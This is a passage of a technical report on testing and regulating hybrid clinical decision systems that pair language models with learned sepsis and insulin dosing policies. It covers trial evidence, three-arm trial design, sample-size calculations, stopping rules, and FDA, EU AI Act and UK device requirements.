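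A neural network called COMPOSER calculates a risk score every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model Mixtral 8x7B looks for signs and symptoms in the patient's notes. It checks for each one three times, and the system uses the majority answer. A formula then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as worsening heart failure. The system sends an alert only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

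Between 1 May and 15 June 2024, the system processed 754 eligible emergency visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. Staff did not see the alerts.

| System and data | Sepsis cases detected | Alerts that were correct | False alarms per patient-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone, silent running | 70.8% | 25.1% | 0.034 |
| COMPOSER-LLM, silent running | 70.8% | 58.2% | 0.0086 |
| COMPOSER-LLM, past records | 72.1% | 52.9% | 0.0087 |

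Performance held up on live notes, even though some were incomplete. But the 58.2% is probably too high because of how Shashikumar and colleagues counted alerts. They counted an alert for a patient with sepsis as correct if severe sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. This rule may explain part of the advantage over COMPOSER alone. The analysis also included only patients whose risk score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the 70.8% omits any sepsis cases that COMPOSER never scored above that threshold.

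The same hospitals had earlier used COMPOSER with visible alerts, and deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms. That earlier deployment was a quality improvement project without randomisation, and COMPOSER did not yet include a language model.

### Learned policies that have reached patients

Most learned treatment policies have not reached silent running or trials with patients. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a ventilation policy that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026. Patients whose care more closely matched the policy's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a Seoul hospital and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. But nobody had assigned patients to the policy, and doctors' choices may match its recommendations most closely in patients who are already recovering. *Optimization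 of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also relied on past records.

*AI Clinician XP2*, Veeva's copy of a trial registration, describes a study in which the AI Clinician policy runs in real time in intensive care and senior doctors evaluate it. The 64 participants include both doctors and patients. The study excludes patients who are not receiving full active care, which should reduce the problem of treatment being withdrawn at the end of life. The doctors' evaluations can show whether the advice seems sensible, but not whether it saves lives.

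Testing has gone further for insulin policies. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a system called RL-DITR in stages, from past records to hospital patients. In a bedside study of 20 patients, endocrinologists reviewed its regimens twice, at least two weeks apart, and adopted 77.5% the second time, far more than the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. The study did not test whether the doctors would still notice a bad dose, so the increase could also be the start of automation bias.

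Doctors then treated 16 patients for five days and adopted 90.2% of the system's recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed (1.2% on the first day, 1.3% on the last). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients the true risk could have been as high as 17%. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have occurred under ordinary hospital care.

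RL-DITR, which has been used with patients, combines a treatment policy with a small language model, ClinicalBERT. ClinicalBERT reads the notes and marks each of 40 symptoms as present or absent for the policy. It only labels text, so it could not have written a summary or a persuasive rationale. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and invented symptoms, was 94.5%, but Wang and colleagues measured this on samples from the training set and do not report how often a wrong label changed a dose. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which a large language model and a learned treatment policy together influenced patients' treatment.

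*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial, probably of the same system, RL-DITR. The paper describes the system only as AI-based, but six of its authors also worked on RL-DITR, and it cites an earlier proof-of-concept trial. The trial randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses set by the system and reviewed by doctors each morning, or to doses set by senior endocrinologists.

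Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% CI −2.7 to 8.0) met the trial's non-inferiority criterion, which allowed a shortfall of up to 6 points. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL was similar (3.3% and 3.1%), and neither group had severe hypoglycaemia. Because only 75 patients used the system, its true risk of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as about 4%.

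Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The trial is good evidence that the doses were reasonable for these patients, but it hardly tested whether doctors would stop a bad dose. It excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease or serious infections, so the results do not apply to insulin dosing in sepsis.

Other insulin algorithms have also done well. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) reports a trial in which time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% among people given weekly dose advice, and from 50.2% to 55.3% among those who monitored themselves. But *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, cautions that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods. Success with one algorithm is therefore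 weak evidence that another will work.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Trials of language-model support have been much larger. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a patient's record as the clinician fills it in, and returns advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

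Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI Consult but is compatible with no effect. Adjustment may have reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic would have made the result less dependent on the adjustment.

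Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

AI Consult improved the quality of diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes. An earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. The better decisions recorded in the notes did not clearly improve patients' health, perhaps because most patients recover anyway.

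The trial also recorded how clinicians responded, which silent running cannot do. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An expert panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%, although it had rated most of the advice as safe and appropriate. Much of the possible benefit may have been lost because of how clinicians responded.

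### A three-arm trial for a hybrid

Suppose a sepsis hybrid has passed silent running and small supervised use. A randomised trial could compare three arms:

- **Usual care:** doctors choose fluids and vasopressors themselves.
- **Policy alone:** doctors also see a recommended dose, based only on structured data.
- **Policy with language model:** the system also uses facts from the notes and shows a written rationale.

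The trial needs to compare the second and third arms because a hybrid can beat usual care even if its language model does harm. If mortality were 30% with usual care, 26% with the policy alone and 28% with the hybrid, a trial without the policy-only arm would show only that the hybrid improved on usual care. A hospital that installed the hybrid on that evidence would have two more deaths per hundred patients than if it had installed the policy alone.

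The policy in the second arm needs to be trained separately without notes, since a policy trained with facts from notes may behave badly when those facts are missing. The comparison then measures the combined effect of everything the language model does. To separate the effect of the extracted facts from that of the rationale, the trial would need another arm that uses the facts but hides the rationale.

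Doctors who see the policy's advice for one patient may treat the next patient differently, even if that patient is in the usual-care arm. Randomising whole intensive care units reduces this problem. University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a suitable design, in which groups of patients switch between two thresholds for adding a second vasopressor. In a hybrid trial, each unit could use all three arms in random order for several months each. A trial could instead randomise individual patients through the electronic record, as in the pilot of about 300 patients described in FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*. This is simpler to run but does not stop doctors from carrying the advice over to other patients.

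The hybrid should also run silently in the usual-care arm. Researchers could then compare the doses that similar patients received when doctors saw its advice and when they did not. They would also have to check what each screen displays, because in the Kenyan trial a configuration error gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult.

### How many patients a mortality difference requires

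For two arms of equal size with expected mortality $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of patients needed per arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false positive and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If the policy lowers mortality from 30% to 27%,

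$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.30\times0.70+0.27\times0.73)}{0.03^2}\approx3{,}550$$

Three arms allow three comparisons, which increases the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides $\alpha$ by three, which raises 7.85 to 10.47 and $n$ to about 4,740. Patients in the same unit also tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. The Kenyan trial allowed for this by multiplying its sample size by 1.5. With the same factor, the hybrid trial needs about 7,100 patients per arm, or 21,300 in total.

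| Mortality in the two arms | Per arm, one comparison | Per arm, three comparisons | Total for three arms, with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 1,660 | 7,500 |
| 30% and 27% | 3,550 | 4,740 | 21,300 |
| 30% and 29% | 32,600 | 43,500 | 196,000 |

If 60 intensive care units each enrolled 120 patients a year, the middle row would take about three years.

Even a reduction of 3 points may be optimistic. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (ARISE FLUIDS Investigators, 2026) compared early vasopressors and restricted fluid with more fluid and later vasopressors. Although the two approaches differ considerably, the first did not give patients more days alive and out of hospital by day 90. A policy that adjusts the same treatments more finely may have only a small average effect, though it could still help some patients.

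The language model's own effect is likely to be smaller still. If it lowered mortality from 27% to 26%, a trial would need about 40,800 patients per arm to detect the difference, before allowing for clustering. A more practical main outcome for measuring the language model's effect is the share of patients who receive at least one unsafe dose, as judged by experts who do not know which arm the patient was in. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% takes about 1,800 patients per arm, or 2,700 with clustering. A trial large enough for the mortality comparison would have more than enough patients for this one.

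### Stopping rules and overrides

An independent board should review the results during the trial. The Kenyan trial's board held an early safety review after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. The researchers set no formal rules for stopping early if the benefit was clear, reasoning that AI Consult only advised clinicians.

A sepsis hybrid influences the use of dangerous drugs more directly, so its trial should have rules for stopping early for either harm or benefit. If the board tested for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 14%. Trials therefore commonly require much stronger evidence, such as $p<0.001$, before stopping early for benefit. A board may reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm.

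Deaths accumulate slowly, so the trial also needs a rule for pausing based on the doses. Suppose the estimate from silent running is that one recommendation in 1,000 will lead to an unsafe dose that a doctor accepts. Four or more such doses in the first 1,000 recommendations would then occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so that many would justify pausing the arm. One dose based on another patient's record should be enough to pause it, because the same fault could affect any patient.

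For every recommendation, the system should record the doctor's initial plan, the advice, the final order, the dose the patient received and the reason for any override. An override rate alone is hard to interpret. The 1% rate in the trial by Ying and colleagues, for example, could be due to excellent advice or careless approval. Experts should therefore review a random sample of both accepted and refused recommendations.

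The main analysis should keep every patient in their assigned arm, even if their doctor refused all the advice. Comparing only patients whose doctors followed it would bring back the problem with VentPilot's ventilator-free days.

### What DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI ask for

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, covers early live studies of AI decision support, such as those with small-scale, supervised use. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the system, its users and the setting. They should also report how far users followed the system's advice, errors and harms, how easy the system was to use, and any changes they made to it during the study.

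CONSORT-AI, from 2020, extends the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, what data it needed, and how they handled missing or poor data. They should also explain what expertise users needed, how the output affected decisions, and how they looked for performance errors.

The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI. Its report gives the GPT-4o release and settings, and the researchers published the full prompt. A hybrid needs version numbers for at least the language model, the prompt, the policy and the code that converts units between them. Researchers should also report errors separately for each interface, which neither guideline specifically requires. Both guidelines concern what researchers publish, so a badly designed trial can still comply with them.

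### Monitoring after an update

A trial's result applies to the versions that the researchers tested. Improving one component can make the whole system less safe, as in the PharmMesh error log. Suppose a language model recognised heart failure only when the notes described it prominently. The policy would have learned about that label mainly from severe cases, and might give patients with the label very little fluid. If a supplier then replaced the language model with a better one that also labelled mild cases, patients with mild heart failure might receive too little fluid.

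Updating the policy carries a different risk. Records collected after the system goes into use include doses that doctors chose because the old policy recommended them. These records contain less evidence about other doses, and a new policy trained on them may treat the old policy's mistakes as normal care.

Before any update, developers can run stored cases through the old and new versions of the whole system and have clinicians review the patients whose recommended dose differs most. The new version can then run silently beside the old one. A regulator may also have to approve the change first.

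Gradual drift can also occur without an update, for example when a hospital introduces a new note template. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe the original COMPOSER, which they designed to label unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of scoring them. That check covers the structured data, so it might not detect a change in what a language model extracts from the notes.

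Hospitals would notice drift sooner in the recommended doses than in the death rate. Detecting a rise in mortality from 30% to 33% between two periods takes about 3,760 patients in each, or more than three years per period at 100 patients a month. Detecting a rise from 3% to 6% in the share of recommendations at the highest vasopressor level takes about 750 recommendations per period. At 18 reviews per patient, that is about 42 patients, though the real number would be higher because reviews of the same patient tend to be similar. Such a rise might only mean that sicker patients are arriving, so staff would need to check a sample of charts before attributing it to the system.

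## What laws and standards require before use

A hospital can sometimes buy decision support software that has not been tested in a trial, because regulators do not always require one. Their requirements depend on whether the law counts the software as a medical device and on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do.

### When US law treats decision support as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but its four criteria come from the statute, and software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four.

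| Criterion | A sepsis hybrid that recommends one dose |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from monitors and laboratory instruments | Probably fails if it uses frequent vital signs, because the FDA treats hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern |
| Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Notes and single laboratory results qualify, but patterns do not |
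| Supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Fails, because one dose is a specific treatment output |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation | Doubtful, and fails if the decision is urgent |

As an exception to the third criterion, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A choice between fluid and norepinephrine seldom has only one clinically appropriate option.

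A hybrid could suggest several doses instead of one. The FDA's examples of software that can fall outside device regulation include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. Listing several doses would help a sepsis hybrid meet the third criterion, but not the first or the fourth.

Insulin systems for patients do not qualify for the exclusion, which covers only software for health professionals. The controller by Lops and colleagues would also fail the first criterion because it reads a glucose sensor every three minutes.

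### A rationale written after the dose

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's inputs and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. The aim is for clinicians to rely mainly on their own judgment.

When a language model writes the rationale after the policy has chosen the dose, the clinician can check the facts in the rationale but not the estimated values the policy based the dose on.

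One of the FDA's examples supports this reading. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the clinician receives no information about the key variables behind its recommendations. A rationale written after the recommendation could be worse than no information if it names variables that had no influence.

The rationale should not satisfy the criterion if the screen does not show the policy's actual inputs, the estimated values of the alternatives and the number of similar patients who had received each one. A developer could reply that the FDA allows complex and proprietary methods, that the guidance sets no explicit test of whether a generated explanation matches the computation, and that the clinician also has the chart and the treatment guidelines. This argument would be stronger if the screen showed that information.

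### A dose for septic shock

The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation, so even a faithful rationale would not be enough. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. Its examples of device software include a sepsis alarm.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". A vasopressor dose for a patient in shock would surely qualify, even with a four-hour review cycle, because the patient may need the drug within minutes of the review. A daily insulin plan for a stable hospital patient is less certain to qualify.

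Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case of such urgency, in which a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. He was told to go ahead because of the alert but refused, and a doctor ordered dopamine instead. The warning sign was visible at the bedside, but acting on it meant refusing a direct instruction. This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case.

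### What the FDA accepted for an insulin agent

A sepsis hybrid would therefore almost certainly be a device, and the evidence it needs depends on the route to market. Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval.

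The FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc collects glucose readings and symptoms from adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text, then returns insulin instructions. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as the first cleared software device that uses patient-facing language models. UpDoc's doses follow a protocol that the patient's provider sets, so it is not a hybrid of a language model and a reinforcement learning policy.

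FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists no clinical studies. The company submitted usability studies, software tests and a risk analysis, and compared UpDoc with an existing insulin calculator called d-Nav. That evidence is a reasonable basis for clearing fixed dosing rules, which a reviewer can read, but it would be a weak one for a learned policy, whose doses nobody can check against a written protocol.

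The summary published with the clearance letter (FDA, 2025) describes two safeguards. UpDoc limits how much the dose can change at once. It also locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom the protocol does not cover. Neither would necessarily catch a plausible but wrong glucose value, such as 180 mg/dL recorded as 160.

### A new language model under an unchanged policy

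Device makers normally need a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let them obtain approval for some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI devices is dated 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. The version it replaced, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

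If a company replaces the language model in a hybrid sepsis system but leaves the reinforcement learning policy unchanged, how that change is treated depends on the plan.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The plan describes the replacement, and the new model passes every test | The company can install it and document the change |
| The plan describes the replacement, but the new model fails a test | The company cannot install it under the plan, and would probably need a new submission |
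| The plan does not mention the replacement | The company must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and make a new submission if so |

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) summarises the last case more strictly, saying that any change outside the plan needs a new submission. The clearance letter for UpDoc requires one only if the departure from the plan is a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The difference is small for a hybrid system, because a new language model that extracts heart failure more often would change the policy's inputs and therefore its doses. The company could hardly argue that keeping the same policy leaves the device unchanged.

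A plan for this replacement should specify which fields the new model may supply and require the usual comparison of old and new versions on stored cases. It should also state the acceptable rate of unsafe changes, because the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 even if none are found in 3,000 cases.

UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, languages and data sources, but its published categories do not include a new language model. The FDA's summary mentions six categories but lists only five. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, pass 100% of the software tests and produce no unit conversion errors. These targets are sensible for fixed rules, but a language model might pass every test only because the tests were easy, so a hybrid's plan also needs error limits for difficult cases.

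A supplier may also update a hosted model without involving the device maker. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes. Without a fixed version, a device maker might learn of an update only after doses have changed.

### What the FDA is considering next

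In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The agency's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 of them. Formal policy could still be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

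The paper ranks software by how independently it acts and by the consequences of a wrong output. Advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. The FDA also proposes tests of weight-based dosing, unit conversions and implausible values.

The FDA paper's most relevant proposal for hybrids, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is to evaluate the final device as configured for real use, not the language model or another "isolated subcomponent". A company could no longer rely on separate tests of the language model and the policy. The proposed clinical evidence ranges from past records and silent running, which the FDA calls shadow deployment, to prospective trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled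 Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

The most contentious question is whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from lower initial costs, but its point that a study tests only one version is sound. The exchange looks poor for vasopressors, because a hospital could need years to detect a rise in deaths. It is more defensible for advice that a patient or clinician has time to check and reverse.

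### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A hybrid system for vasopressor dosing would probably be in class III. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or higher. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation, which is a study in patients, unless one of the regulation's exceptions applies.

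The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require assessment by a notified body. The provider must then also manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs, and show adequate accuracy and robustness. The notified body checks compliance with these duties as part of the device assessment.

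These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as their start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a company planning a launch between those dates should check the amended text in the EU's Official Journal. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would apply to them only through later device rules.

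Since August 2025, the AI Act has required suppliers of general-purpose language models to give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limitations. This information should help a hybrid system's developer, but it does not replace tests of the finished system.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

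- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The last duty is harder to meet when a system controls a drug such as norepinephrine, because stopping the drug can itself be dangerous. A clear rationale can help meet one duty by making the output easier to understand, but it may hinder another by encouraging the clinician to accept the output.

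Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each dose or set a minimum share of unsafe doses that people must catch. A provider could give doctors an override button and train them to use it without showing how many would use it in time. Even in the simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians failed to stop 17% of extreme doses. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

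### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to software as they do to other devices, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces them. Their classification rules are older than the EU's, and software that only gives advice can fall into class I, where manufacturers assess their own products. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

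In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs the system to do the same for its own use of it. The installing organisation's safety case could cover faults that the manufacturer would never see, such as a ward that charts norepinephrine per hour instead of per minute.

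### ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 at an interface

Two international standards describe much of the engineering work behind these rules. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices, and IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. Companies can choose other methods, but regulators widely accept both standards. The FDA's summary for UpDoc refers to IEC 62304.

| Standard | What it requires at an interface | What it leaves open for a learned component |
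|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Identify foreseeable sequences of events that could lead to harm, estimate their probability and severity, add controls and verify that they work | How to estimate the probability that a language model omits a fact, and what risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | Define the interfaces between software items, test the items together and control changes | How to specify correct output for every case, how many cases to test and how to judge training data |

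IEC 62304 requires the most work when a software failure could cause death or serious injury, as a wrong vasopressor dose could. The developer must then document a detailed design for each interface. A good design would state the unit of every dose, which would prevent confusion between hourly and per-minute rates.

When the language model misses a diagnosis of heart failure, it still returns "no heart failure" in the right field and format, so the interface works as specified even though the fact is wrong. ISO 14971 requires the company to consider this hazard but does not prescribe a method for measuring how often it happens.

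IEC 62304 also has rules for bought-in software that was not developed under the standard. The company using the software must state what it needs from it and review any published list of known faults. This works well for a database, but a language model's supplier is unlikely to publish how often the model misses heart failure in one hospital's notes, so the company must measure that itself. BS/AAMI 34971 is a separate guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it cannot supply an acceptable error rate for every use.

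Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's discussion paper proposes ways to test generative AI without explaining how to write the design requirements that should determine the pass marks. For a hybrid system, companies can set those requirements by starting from the dose. For example, a hypothetical requirement could allow no more than 1 in 10,000 recommendations to become unsafe because of a missing diagnosis.

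### Utah's experiment with prescription renewals

Utah has relaxed the requirement that a clinician approve each action. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the state lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The system has no learned dosing policy, so it is not a hybrid of the kind this report covers, but the agreement is an example of what a regulator might accept in place of individual approval.

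The announced conditions limit the system to renewals of about 190 common drugs. They exclude pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections, which rules out insulin and norepinephrine. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs in that class without prior review. The system must also refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

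Scientific American reports that supporters expect the pilot to save clinicians time, while physician associations oppose the removal of human oversight. The objection is reasonable even for renewals, because a patient's kidney function may have worsened since the last prescription, or a new drug may interact with the old one. The patient answering the chatbot's questions may not know that either matters.

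The initial review is a useful but limited safeguard. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. Whether that is tolerable depends on the drug and on how soon someone would notice a mistake. The same review would provide much weaker evidence of safety for a sepsis hybrid, whose doses change with the patient's condition and can do harm within minutes.

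### What is required and what researchers recommend

| | Evidence before use | Human oversight | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on the route, and a 510(k) may need no clinical study | No general duty to have a clinician approve each dose | New submission for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them |
| European Union | Clinical evaluation for all devices, and normally a study in patients for class III | Article 14, once the high-risk duties apply | Notified body reviews significant changes; the AI Act will exempt some planned changes to systems that keep learning |
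| United Kingdom | Depends on the device class, plus safety cases in the NHS in England | No general duty to approve each dose; hospitals in England set controls in their safety cases | Manufacturer and hospital reassess the risks |

None of these laws and standards specifically requires the most informative tests of a hybrid system. The next table compares the legal duties with what the research supports.

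| Subject | Typical legal duty | What researchers recommend or their findings support |
|---|---|---|
| Errors between components | Analyse risks and test the software | Insert known faults and follow them to the dose |
| Rationale | Give users enough information to understand the output | Test whether the rationale reflects what changed the dose |
| Clinical evidence | Provide evidence in proportion to the risk | Run the system silently, then compare it with usual care and with the policy alone |
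| Oversight | Make it possible for people to intervene | Measure how many unsafe doses they stop |
| New language model | Assess whether the change is significant | Run the same cases through the old and new versions of the whole system |

A regulator can still ask for any of these tests when it reviews a product. In the United States, companies can discuss their testing and change control plans with the FDA before they submit, so the developer of a hybrid system can try to settle how to test the interface before collecting evidence.
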